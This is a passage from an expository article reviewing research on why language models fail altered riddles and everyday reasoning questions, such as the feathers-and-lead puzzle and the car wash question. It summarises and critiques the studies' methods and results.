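These replies match the scores in the 2023 paper: two out of five for GPT-3, one for Luminous and none for OPT. GPT-4 got all five right. When Luminous did not choose, it wrote about the definition of the kilogram instead.

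For the hint, the researchers gave each model an unfinished sentence that began with the claim that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers and broke off after "what most people say, but in reality". GPT-3 completed it with "they weigh the same". Zečević and colleagues point out that the hint contains no new facts about weight, and compare it to the way people warn each other about a trick question. They also note that GPT-3 did not simply reverse its earlier answer. Luminous and OPT still answered that the feathers were heavier.

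GPT-3 answered correctly with the hint, so its original error was not due to a missing fact. It is less clear why the hint worked. The hint warned of a mistake, but it also replaced the question with a sentence to complete, and an article explaining the riddle might well contain a similar sentence. Giving GPT-3 the unfinished sentence without the warning, or the question with the warning, would have separated the two effects.

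### A kilogram of feathers against a pound of lead

Roitblat asked ChatGPT which weighs more, a kilogram of feathers or a pound of lead. ChatGPT replied that they weigh the same, "approximately 1 kilogram", and that the only difference was the units. It then correctly stated that a kilogram is 2.20462 pounds, but still concluded that the weights were equivalent.

The reply is confidently wrong, but it contradicts itself, so a careful reader could catch the error without looking anything up. As with GPT-3, the model could produce the relevant fact but did not use it properly.

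Roitblat concludes that the question's wording determined the answer, because it so closely resembled the thousands of examples in which the weights are equal. His search counts support this explanation. The only page he found with the exact question dated from March 2024, well after ChatGPT's training, and did not include an answer.

But Roitblat reports only one reply, from an unnamed version of ChatGPT, and no comparison with other materials. If ChatGPT had also said that a kilogram of rice and a pound of sugar weigh the same, the problem would be comparing units and would have little to do with the riddle. If it had answered that question correctly, his explanation would be much stronger.

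*Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024) reports a success on a related question, in which o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, had to compare a pound of water, two pounds of bricks, a pound of feathers and three pounds of air. The model mentioned the classic riddle and a possible trick, but then compared the stated weights and correctly chose the air. Choosing the densest material, the bricks, or giving the riddle's usual answer, "the same", would have been wrong. However, all the weights were in pounds, so the question did not test the conversion that ChatGPT misused.

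No published study seems to have tested the feathers question on models from 2025 or 2026. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) found that models did worse on altered riddles when they had memorised the originals better, but none of its 30 pairs of riddles is about feathers. It is therefore unclear how often current models make either error.

### Possible causes

GPT-3's error is compatible with distribution shift, because the test used kilograms and "metal" instead of the much more common pounds and lead. But Zečević and colleagues did not test the common wording, so we cannot tell whether GPT-3 would have done better on it. ChatGPT's error also occurred on a rare question, although most of the words were familiar. Rarity alone does not explain why ChatGPT gave that particular wrong answer. Roitblat's explanation needs both a rare detail (the mixed units) and a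 common riddle that the model could confuse the question with.

Kalai and colleagues list misconceptions in the training text as a separate cause of error, which they call "garbage in, garbage out". If enough people write that lead is heavier, a model may repeat it. This could explain why GPT-3 chose metal over feathers. It is a weaker explanation for GPT-3's claims that a kilogram of metal outweighs a kilogram of rock and that a kilogram of lead outweighs a kilogram of metal, since probably few people have written either. It also fits ChatGPT's reply poorly. Hardly anyone believes that a pound equals a kilogram, and the reply itself gives the right conversion, so if ChatGPT copied anything, it was probably a correct answer to a different question.

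A model might learn the shortcut of naming the denser material whenever someone asks what is heavier. GPT-3 named the denser material in all three equal-weight questions that gave no hint, if we count lead as denser than a typical metal. A model that picked one of the two materials at random would do the same one time in eight, so this is suggestive but not strong evidence. OPT chose the denser material in only one of three questions. The shortcut cannot explain ChatGPT's reply, because it would have produced the answer "lead".

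A density shortcut is also compatible with distribution shift. Choosing the denser material as the heavier one works for most everyday comparisons of objects of similar size, such as a handful of metal and a handful of feathers. If the training text contained mostly such comparisons, a model could learn the shortcut and then fail when a question states equal weights. It would fail because the question differs from those comparisons, and the shortcut would lead it to name the denser material.

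The most likely explanation for why OPT and Luminous failed the feathers question seems to be that they are poor models in general. OPT answered only seven of the 36 physics questions correctly, and it often repeated the question or produced a list of options instead of answering. It justified choosing the feathers by saying that a kilogram of feathers is heavier than a kilogram of metal, which just restates the answer.

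The case is less clear for ChatGPT. The model had the conversion available, but its training may not have taught it to apply the conversion reliably, which would still make it a poor model in Kalai and colleagues' sense. o1-preview's success does not show whether ChatGPT failed because the prompt was unfamiliar or because it had learned the rule poorly, since reasoning could help in either case, as with letter counting.

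GPT-3's replies best fit a shortcut of judging weight by density, while ChatGPT's reply fits a confusion with the original riddle. Distribution shift may have contributed to both, but neither test isolates its effect.

### What a single prompt can show

One wrong answer proves that a model can make a particular error, but shows very little about how often it does, because each answer depends on a random draw. If a model's error rate on a question were below 5%, a single attempt would produce an error less than 5% of the time. One observed error is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is at least 5%, but the rate could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. Ten errors in ten attempts would be equally good evidence that the rate is at least 74%.

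Even this assumes that the person chose the question in advance and would have reported the result either way. Someone who tries 20 trick questions, each with a 5% error rate, has a 64% chance of finding at least one error to publish. A striking example may therefore come from someone who got mostly correct answers and didn't report them.

Repeating the same prompt would give a better estimate of the error rate, but researchers need related questions to identify the cause. Peinl and Wirth ask what happens when a ball is dropped, varying the height of the drop and the ball's material. A model that always replies "it bounces", even for a glass ball, has evidently not taken the material into account.

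Researchers could replace the riddle's feathers and lead with a less famous pair that also differs greatly in density, such as cork and zinc. If rarity causes the errors, a model should do worse on a pound of cork and a pound of zinc than on the original. If it copies a common misconception, it should do worse on the original. If it judges weight by density, it should do about equally badly on both. Researchers could then ask the model to compare a kilogram of one material with a pound of the other, using both pairs. A model that replies "the same" only for feathers and lead is probably repeating the riddle's answer, whereas one that also does so for cork and zinc probably has trouble with units. A model such as OLMo would suit this experiment because researchers could check how common each wording is in its training text.

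Publishing an example can also change how later models respond to it. The question and its correct answer may enter the training text, or developers may train a model directly on the question. A later model could then answer that question correctly without being better at comparing weights.

Zečević and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have answered all the weight questions correctly because it had seen them in training. It was the only model they tested that was trained after they published an earlier version of the study. They had also sent their questions to OpenAI's models under terms that allowed the company to use the questions. They call the idea speculative and say they cannot prove that any of this affected GPT-4.

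Some of GPT-4's improvement was probably real. On another 15 questions, about chains of causes that included invented words such as "Quab", GPT-4 got 13 right and GPT-3 got five. Zečević and colleagues do not give the same warning about training data for those questions. But the questions do not involve comparing weights, so we cannot use them to determine whether GPT-4 compared the kilograms or had learned the answer from the earlier paper. New pairs of materials would give a cleaner test, at least until they are published and could enter training data.

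## Famous puzzles with one detail changed

ChatGPT once replied that a kilogram of feathers and a pound of lead weigh the same, which is the right answer to the better-known question about a pound of each. Researchers can provoke such errors deliberately with altered puzzles, which are well-known puzzles with a detail changed so that the usual answer is wrong. Most models do much worse on these than on the originals, and the familiar wording seems to cause much of the drop.

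### How the old answer wins

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In an altered version, he leaves on Monday, the day after Sunday, so there is no trick.

During pretraining, a model may encounter the original many times, usually followed by the answer about the horse. Each time, the training algorithm makes that answer a little more probable after those words. Because the cowboy leaves on Sunday in every copy, the model can predict the answer from the cowboy, the town and the closing question, with no added penalty for ignoring the day he leaves. Training therefore does little to make the answer depend on that day.

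When a user types the Monday version, the other words still make the horse answer probable, and "Monday" may not reduce that probability enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shared words favour the horse answer over the plain one by 200 to 1, and "Monday" favours the plain answer by 20 to 1. If the model in effect multiplies these odds, the horse answer still leads by 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. In this way a model can respond to the change and still give the old answer with high confidence. A careful reader would give the plain answer, because "Monday" removes the only thing that needed explaining.

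The first words of the answer add to the effect, because once the model has written "The horse's name", the most probable next words are "is Sunday", whichever version of the puzzle the user typed.

### The law of knowledge overshadowing

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how often this kind of error happens. They use "knowledge overshadowing" to mean that a common fact suppresses a rarer one with similar wording. In their example, a model names Kim Jong Un as a famous singer in North Korea, because "North Korea" outweighs "singer".

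They consider two sets of training statements that share most of their words. The *m* statements in the popular set lead to answer A, and the *n* statements in the rarer set lead to answer B. Each statement also has words that distinguish its set from the other. Overshadowing occurs when a prompt contains the rarer set's distinguishing words but the model gives answer A.

The law has three variables. Relative popularity is P = *m*/*n*. Relative length, L, is the total number of shared and distinctive tokens divided by the number of distinctive tokens. The question about the singer has seven words, of which only "singer" is distinctive, so L is 7 if each word is one token. Model size is S.

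The quantity to predict is the relative hallucination rate, R. It is the rate at which the model gives answer A to the rarer prompts, divided by the rate at which it gives answer A to the popular ones. For example, if the model answers A to 45% of the rarer prompts and 90% of the popular ones, R is 0.5. The fitted equations are:

R(P) = α log(P / P₀)

R(L) = β log(L / L₀)

R(S) = γ log(S / S₀)

Here α, β, γ, P₀, L₀ and S₀ are constants the researchers fitted to their data. Because of the logarithm, equal ratios have equal effects, so raising P from 5 to 10 adds as much to R as raising it from 50 to 100.

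To fit these lines, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on strings of randomly chosen tokens, so no other knowledge could interfere. They changed one variable at a time, varying P from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100, and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. In related experiments, they trained existing models further on invented facts, such as five events with the location "Dubai" and one with "Istanbul". The lines fitted to the random strings predicted the hallucination rates on these tasks with an average relative error of 8.0%, which would be four percentage points if the true rate were 50%.

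That is a good result for a rule carried over from meaningless strings to sentences. But the researchers chose the ratios themselves, and they say that precisely measuring the popularity of real-world knowledge is still an open problem. The lines also can't hold for all values, since R would be negative when P is below P₀, and no model can give answer A more than 100% of the time. Three separate lines also don't show what happens when two variables change together.

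The law is also difficult to apply to altered puzzles because, if an altered version never occurs in the training text, *n* is zero and P has no value. In the experiments, the rarer fact had always appeared in the training text at least once, and the model failed to use it. With a new puzzle, the model has to work out the answer, which is a different task even if the old answer interferes in the same way.

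Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, based on an upper limit on the model's error on new examples of the popular statement. One term of this limit is √(log(1/δ) / (2*m*)), where δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. The term shrinks as the number of examples, *m*, grows, so a model that has seen more of them should extend the popular answer to new cases more reliably. They argue that it then also extends the answer to cases where that answer is wrong. This explains the direction of the effect, but the term falls as 1/√*m*, so the evidence for the logarithmic form comes from the experiments.

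Some of their tests on ordinary models are more like altered puzzles. One instruction is to write a quotation that begins "actions speak louder than" but ends with "thoughts". On proverbs like this, Llama 2 7B gave the requested ending 28.8% of the time and Mistral 7B 31.3%.

Another test changed Schrödinger's thought experiment so that the cat is already dead when it is put in the box. In the original, the cat has a 50% chance of being alive when someone opens the box. GPT-4o correctly answered 0% for the dead cat when the question was short, but 50% when a longer version described the contents of the box. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the greater relative length. But the longer prompt also resembled the original thought experiment more closely, so a fair test of length would add the same amount of unrelated text.

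Popularity does not explain every such error. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, OLMo named Albert Einstein. The researchers counted 11,365 relevant affirmative mentions and 7,265 negative ones in its training text. A ratio of 1.6 to 1 seems too small to explain the answer, and language models are known to ignore the word "not" in other settings.

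### Thirty riddles and their altered twins

Fascendini and colleagues made the most direct comparison between models and people. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick, while keeping the structure and approximate length. One riddle offers three doors, which lead to a fire, an assassin and a lion that has not eaten for three years. The lion's door is the safest because the lion must have starved. In the altered version, the first room is empty and the lion has gone only three days without food, so the first door is now the safest and the old answer is wrong.

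Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, which gave 5,400 responses. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the responses, and its grades closely matched those of a person who independently checked 240 of them. The researchers also recruited 100 adults at Princeton University, who each answered six of the questions on paper with no time limit.

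| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

These scores count any answer that logically resolves the question as correct. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only the intended answers, but found that some riddles had other valid solutions. For instance, the cowboy could arrive just after midnight on Sunday, sleep and leave the same day. Under the stricter rule, people scored 36.7% on the originals and 77.4% on the altered versions, and the models' scores still dropped.

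In 90.8% of the mistakes on altered riddles, the model used what the researchers call inventive reasoning, such as wordplay or an unusual reinterpretation, where a plain reading was enough. Overshadowing predicts this kind of mistake, but the model could also have invented a new trick instead of repeating the original riddle's answer. Counting the wrong answers that matched the original solution would better show how often each happened.

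Both people and models adapted their reasoning to the question, but people did so more. People used inventive reasoning on 63.3% of original riddles and 11.6% of altered ones, a difference of about 52 percentage points, so they were not simply taking every question literally. The models used it on 82.7% and 49.7%, a difference of 33 points.

The human scores are less useful for judging whether people resist a familiar answer. The researchers excluded eight human answers because the participant already knew the riddle, whereas the models had probably seen most of the originals. A person who has never heard the riddle about the doors has no old answer to suppress. For a closer comparison, researchers could teach people the original riddles, wait about a week and then give them the altered versions.

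### Does memory cause the errors?

Fascendini and colleagues also tested how well each model remembered the riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle's words and asked it to continue the text word for word. They scored the continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared, in order, with the real text, and counted a score of at least 0.8 as nearly verbatim.

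| Model | Originals correct | Altered versions correct | Riddles recalled nearly verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
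| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of the originals. For individual riddles, better recall predicted a higher chance of solving the original but a lower chance of solving the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in the recall score multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version.

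This is good evidence that memory interferes, because if a riddle were merely easy to understand, models should do better on both versions. But the effect is fairly small. If a model had a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle, an increase of one standard deviation in recall would lower that chance to about 43%, while the average gap between originals and altered versions was 34 percentage points. The recall test may understate the role of memory, since a model can learn a riddle's solution without being able to reproduce its wording. Qwen3.5, for example, closely paraphrased many riddles but reproduced only one nearly verbatim.

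A model can remember a riddle and still solve an altered version of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86.0% of the altered versions, compared with 34.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 46% on altered riddles. The study does not explain what Google did differently.

Part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's advantage may come from hidden reasoning, if the model does some by default. Fascendini and colleagues state that no response came from a model in an extended reasoning mode, but they explicitly switched this mode off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models at their default settings. The results also do not show how the other models would do with time to check the question.

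### RoR-Bench

An earlier paper, *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), did test reasoning models on altered puzzles. Seventeen people collected simple problems in Chinese, mostly brain teasers and children's puzzles, and changed a condition in each so that it needed a different method. Changing only a number was not enough. Moderators checked each pair of original and altered problems for errors and ambiguity. RoR-Bench, the resulting set, has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of problems about images.

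In one pair of problems, two cars start 300 kilometres apart and drive at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour. If they drive towards each other, they meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, failed the altered version.

Yan and colleagues tested 23 models on the text problems, running each problem five times and using GPT-4o to grade the answers. The average score fell by 52 percentage points, from about 73% on the originals to 21% on the altered versions. The strongest models' scores often fell by more than 60 points, with DeepSeek-R1's dropping from 86% to 23%.

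Some of the altered problems have no solution, and the models rarely identified them as unsolvable. On these 32 problems, o1 scored 13.75% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.13%. They account for only a small part of the overall drop in scores. Without them, o1's score on altered problems would rise from about 30% to 34%.

Reasoning before answering made little difference in this test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% on the altered problems with extended reasoning and 26.8% without it, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 23.8% with it and 21.4% without. If a model starts by misreading "away from" as "towards", even a long, careful calculation will give the wrong answer. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the result may not apply to later ones with better training in reasoning.

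The image problems suggest another way that recognition can lead to an error. Many of the originals were famous optical illusions, and scores fell by an average of 35 points. GPT-4.5 dropped from 91% to 18%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped only from 58% to 34%. Yan and colleagues read the responses and found that the OpenAI models were much more likely to name the visual effect behind the image. Naming the effect helps with the real illusion, but it can lead a model to repeat a standard explanation that no longer fits the picture.

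Zhang and colleagues found that larger models are more prone to overshadowing. On RoR-Bench, though, models that scored higher on the original problems also tended to score higher on the altered ones, with a correlation of about 0.72. But in the riddle study, Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the originals and worst on the altered versions. A stronger model has memorized more old answers but is also better at working out new ones, and it is hard to predict which effect will be larger.

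### Could the models be correcting a typo?

The answer to the original riddle may be the helpful one, since people often misremember riddles and type the wrong word. Suppose that out of every 1,000 people who type a famous riddle, ten change a detail by accident and one does so on purpose. Ten of the 11 altered prompts would then be mistakes, and answering the original riddle would usually give people what they wanted.

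Yan and colleagues tested this by adding a statement that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and an instruction to "strictly follow the literal meaning". The table gives the percentage of correct answers, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Original | Altered | Original with instruction | Altered with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86 | 23 | 86 | 26 |
| o1 | 86 | 30 | 86 | 41 |
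| GPT-4.5 | 81 | 27 | 79 | 37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 77 | 27 | 72 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 82 | 21 | 44 | 32 |
| Average of all results | 73 | 21 | 70 | 26 |

The instruction raised the average score on altered problems by only about five points. It also slightly lowered the score on the originals, partly because some answers became pedantic, for example by questioning the definition of "fairness" in a problem about whether a game was fair. With the instruction added to both versions, the average gap between them was still about 44 points. Treating the changes as typos may therefore explain some of the errors, especially for o1 and GPT-4.5, but probably not most of them.

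A sceptic could reply that the instruction does not fully stop the model from reading the prompt charitably. A model may have learned to correct apparent slips from many examples in its training text, without any step that infers what the user meant. One sentence in the prompt might have little effect on that habit. This version of the objection is hard to refute, but it is also hard to distinguish from overshadowing, because in both cases the familiar wording produces the familiar answer and the changed detail has too little influence.

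In a stronger test, Yan and colleagues put the original problem and its solution into the prompt as an example, followed by the altered problem. This makes a typo much less plausible, because the user has just typed the usual wording correctly. Across nine of the main models, accuracy on the altered problems rose by an average of 5 points with the example alone, and by 12.5 points when the literal-meaning instruction was added. Even with both, the highest score was 49%, from o1.

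The typo explanation also fits some changes better than others. "Monday" could be a slip for "Sunday", but few people would accidentally write that all the street lights are working when none are in the original riddle. Many of the altered riddles still end with "How is that possible?", which suggests that there is something puzzling to explain, so it is not unreasonable to look for a trick. But the people in the riddle study had the same cue and gave the plain answer to most of the altered versions.

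A model that suspects a typo, even correctly, could say so. "I assume you meant that he leaves on Sunday" would warn the user, but the answer about the horse alone would not. Neither study reports how often models stated such an assumption. Fascendini and colleagues asked for one definitive answer, which discourages the model from mentioning any doubt, so their results are weak evidence of how confident the models would seem in an ordinary conversation.

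### Altered medical questions

Models also make this kind of error on medical questions. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", without changing the patient's symptoms or the medical facts. A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them.

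All six models did worse on the changed questions, even though they were prompted to reason step by step. The two reasoning models in the study were DeepSeek-R1, which fell from 92.7% to 83.8%, and o3-mini, which fell from 95.6% to 79.4%. The other four fell by between 26.5 and 38.2 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B fell the most, from 80.9% to 42.6%.

Bedi and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a sign that the models rely on familiar answer patterns. But the change also makes the questions harder. In the original, a model with low confidence in every option can still often get the right answer by choosing the most plausible one. The changed version requires enough confidence to reject every treatment or diagnosis listed. Doctors might also lose some points for this reason, but the study did not test any.

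The old answer is also no longer among the options, so the model cannot repeat it. If a familiar pattern misleads the model here, it is probably the pattern of one listed medical option being correct. This may be why reasoning helped more here than on RoR-Bench. A model that first concludes that the patient needs only reassurance, for instance, can then check whether reassurance is on the list and find that it is not. But the size of the advantage is uncertain, because the comparison covers only 68 questions and two reasoning models.

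Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, and at a medical centre in Israel changed details in famous ethical puzzles. In the "Surgeon's Dilemma", a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. Many people are puzzled because they do not realise that the surgeon could be the boy's mother. The researchers changed the puzzle to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother.

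They also changed a well-known case in which religious parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child. In the new version, the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. This is hard to explain as the correction of a typo, because someone who meant that the parents refuse is unlikely to write by mistake that they agree. A hospital that followed the advice would start a dispute with parents who had no objection.

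According to Mind Matters (2025), a news site that quotes the published paper, the researchers ran each question ten times on seven models and found that the models often "revert to responses rooted in familiar associations". The phrases "some models" and "many models" do not give an error rate, so the examples show that the error occurs in medical ethics, but not that it is as common there as in RoR-Bench or the riddle study.

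## The car wash question and answers decided by one detail

A model that fails an altered puzzle may be recalling the answer to the original. Many models also failed the car wash question, which spread online in early 2026 and has no famous original. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces it to a Mastodon user who wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

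### How often models say "walk"

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to the models for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 42 chose walking, usually because 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. In ten further runs, five models chose driving every time, 33 never did and 15 gave mixed answers.

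More capable models did not consistently do better. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and older model, was right all ten times, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times out of ten and GPT-5.2 was never right. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question online, 71.5% correctly chose driving, although some of the others may have tapped a button without reading carefully.

A right answer also doesn't show that the model took the car's location into account. On the single run, Perplexity's Sonar chose driving, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten repeats, it made the same argument but recommended walking every time.

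### Measuring the preference for walking

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured the preference directly in seven models whose parameters anyone can download. They set the distance at 100 metres, added the word "Final:" after the question and compared the probabilities of two possible next words:

s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

A positive score means the model prefers walking. At a score of 2.2, WALK is about nine times as probable as DRIVE, and at 13.8 it is about a million times as probable. Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 to 13.8, so by this measure they were confident in the wrong answer.

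The models wrote no reasoning before the scored word, so the scores may not match the answers they would give in a conversation. GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that preferred driving, chose it in only one of ten runs in Wunderlich's test, which used a different distance and wording.

To find out which part of the question mattered, Li and colleagues replaced either the distance or the goal with a blank. In every model, blanking the distance changed the score more than blanking the goal did, by a factor of 1.3 to 37.1. In the study's first six models, changing the distance always moved the score towards driving. The exact ratios mean little, though, because they depend on the wording of the replacement. With vaguer phrases instead of blanks, the goal mattered more than the distance for GPT-OSS-120B.

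### The coffee shop comparison

Distance should matter for most trips, but it should not decide a trip to the car wash. Li and colleagues therefore varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to buy coffee. The score for coffee should start positive and fall below zero as the distance grows, while the score for the car wash should be negative at every distance.

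| Model | Car wash score at 100 m | Car wash: first distance favouring driving | Coffee shop: first distance favouring driving | Correlation of the two curves | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 1 km | 10 km | 0.97 | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.7 | 200 m | 1 km | 0.97 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.0 | 500 m | 3 km | 0.80 | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.9 | 2 km | 5 km | 0.96 | −2.9 |
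| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.2 | 1 km | 3 km | 0.96 | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.3 | 3 km | Never | 0.94 | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.4 | 10 m | 500 m | 0.92 | −2.5 |

The two curves have similar shapes in every model, but the car wash curve is lower. In effect, the score is the sum of one number for the distance and another for the errand. The errand makes driving more probable, but a short enough distance can outweigh it. A person who understands the errand knows that the car has to be at the car wash, whatever the distance. The similar curves therefore suggest that the models apply a general rule about distance to a case where it doesn't hold.

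The correlations alone are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that fall with distance will correlate to some extent. Stronger evidence is that six models' answers switched from walking to driving when the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away, although the right answer is the same at any distance.

GPT-OSS-120B's correct answer may not reflect a better grasp of the errand. The car wash lowered its score by 2.5 on average, about as much as it lowered the score of Qwen3.5-27B, which got the question wrong. But GPT-OSS-120B had a much weaker preference for walking to begin with, scoring 0.9 for a coffee shop 10 metres away, compared with 6.1 for Qwen3.5-27B.

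Li and colleagues found the same pattern when the user needed petrol or a new tyre. But they tested only these three errands. The curves show how the answer depends on the question, but not what happens inside the model.

### Answers when the requirement is absent

A model that always recommends driving would pass the car wash test. To catch this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ in a single fact. In one version an unstated requirement rules out the tempting option, and in the other it doesn't. Twenty-two people checked the answers. The researchers then ran ten models seven times on each question in July 2026.

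In 16 of the pairs, the requirement was that something had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. When this requirement applied, the models chose the right action 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for other kinds of requirement, such as a shop being open. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, while GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%.

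The models also made the opposite mistake. Across all 100 pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the more demanding action in about 18% of answers where nothing required it, and GPT-5.4 did so in about 31%. The human raters did so about 10% of the time, though this figure is somewhat too low because the researchers used the same ratings to select the questions. Some of the models' correct answers may therefore come from a general preference for the cautious option.

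### Distracting numbers

The 50 metres in the question may mislead models partly because a number can prompt them to calculate. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested this idea with 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The prompts surround the impossible step with figures and procedures. To pass, a model had to point out the problem and not offer a plan that ignored it.

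Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate of the 12 models, at 54.8%, and eight models had pass rates below 30%. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers chose prompts that had made a strong model fail. Models did worse on prompts with more numbers, which fits the idea that the numbers distract them. But the comparison appears to be between different prompts, so those with more numbers may have been harder for other reasons.

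Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. They took cases in which four models had noticed the problem but carried out the request anyway. When they revealed the problem, or asked about the underlying fact without the task, the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence for the cases tested. But depending on the model, 28.6% to 60.0% of all responses never raised the problem, and the experiment doesn't show whether the models had the knowledge in those cases.

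### The effect of prompt wording

Jo tested whether a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's question, could fix the error. The prompt told the model to work through the situation, task, action and result in that order, a method known as STAR from job interviews. In a follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo put the same four steps inside an interview-coaching program's system prompt, which is more than 60 lines long.

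| Model | System prompt | Answers recommending driving |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Role and facts about the user and car | 6 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Role, STAR and facts | 19 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Role and STAR | 100 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Long prompt with STAR, first user profile | 0 of 20 |
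| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Long prompt with STAR, second user profile | 6 of 20 |

One of the facts was that the car was parked in the user's driveway, but the facts helped much less than STAR did. Jo thinks the task step explains the difference. With STAR alone, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in the three failures. Once the model has written that the car must move, "drive" becomes a much more probable continuation.

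Jo argues that instructions in the long prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", made the model answer before it reasoned. One response from a separate trial did begin "Short answer: Walk" and then explain that the user had to drive. But none of the 20 answers with the first profile mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, and at least some should have if the model had merely answered too early and then reasoned properly. The long prompt also asked for answers of 30 to 60 words, which may have left no room for the four steps.

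These small studies each test one question on one Claude model, mostly with 20 trials per prompt. Six successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 54%. The gap between 0 of 20 and 100 of 100 is far too large to be chance, but the long prompt differed in length, role and content all at once, so we cannot tell which change mattered. Jo also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without instructions, so some of its perfect score could come from the newer model rather than from STAR.

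Jo also included no question to which "walk" was the right answer, so the instructions might have made the model favour driving. Li and colleagues, whose paired questions could detect this, tried three reasoning instructions on four models. One instruction was to list the conditions that the goal requires. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved a model's ability to tell the two versions apart, by about four percentage points. Listing the conditions made GPT-5.4 choose the demanding action about five points more often when nothing required it, but hardly more often when something did.

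### Newer models and a now-famous question

The question has become well known, which makes later results harder to interpret. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky says the example no longer works because "It's been learned". This seems too strong, since 36 of 49 models still voted for walking in a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*. In another Opper poll, however, Perplexity's Sonar Pro recommended taking the car and referred to the "AI car wash test" by name. That answer shows that the model had access to a description of the test, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle a new errand.

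Li and colleagues' July 2026 results are a better guide because most of their questions are new. They suggest that some leading models had largely stopped making this error, while others, including GPT-5.4, still made it about half the time. Models released since July may do better.

### An unfamiliar combination or a shortcut

Another IBM researcher, Chris Hay, says models can make such mistakes if they haven't seen that kind of question before. Short walks and car washes are both common topics, but people rarely ask whether to drive to a car wash, because the answer is obvious. The question may therefore be OOD because of the combination of facts it requires, even though its wording is ordinary.

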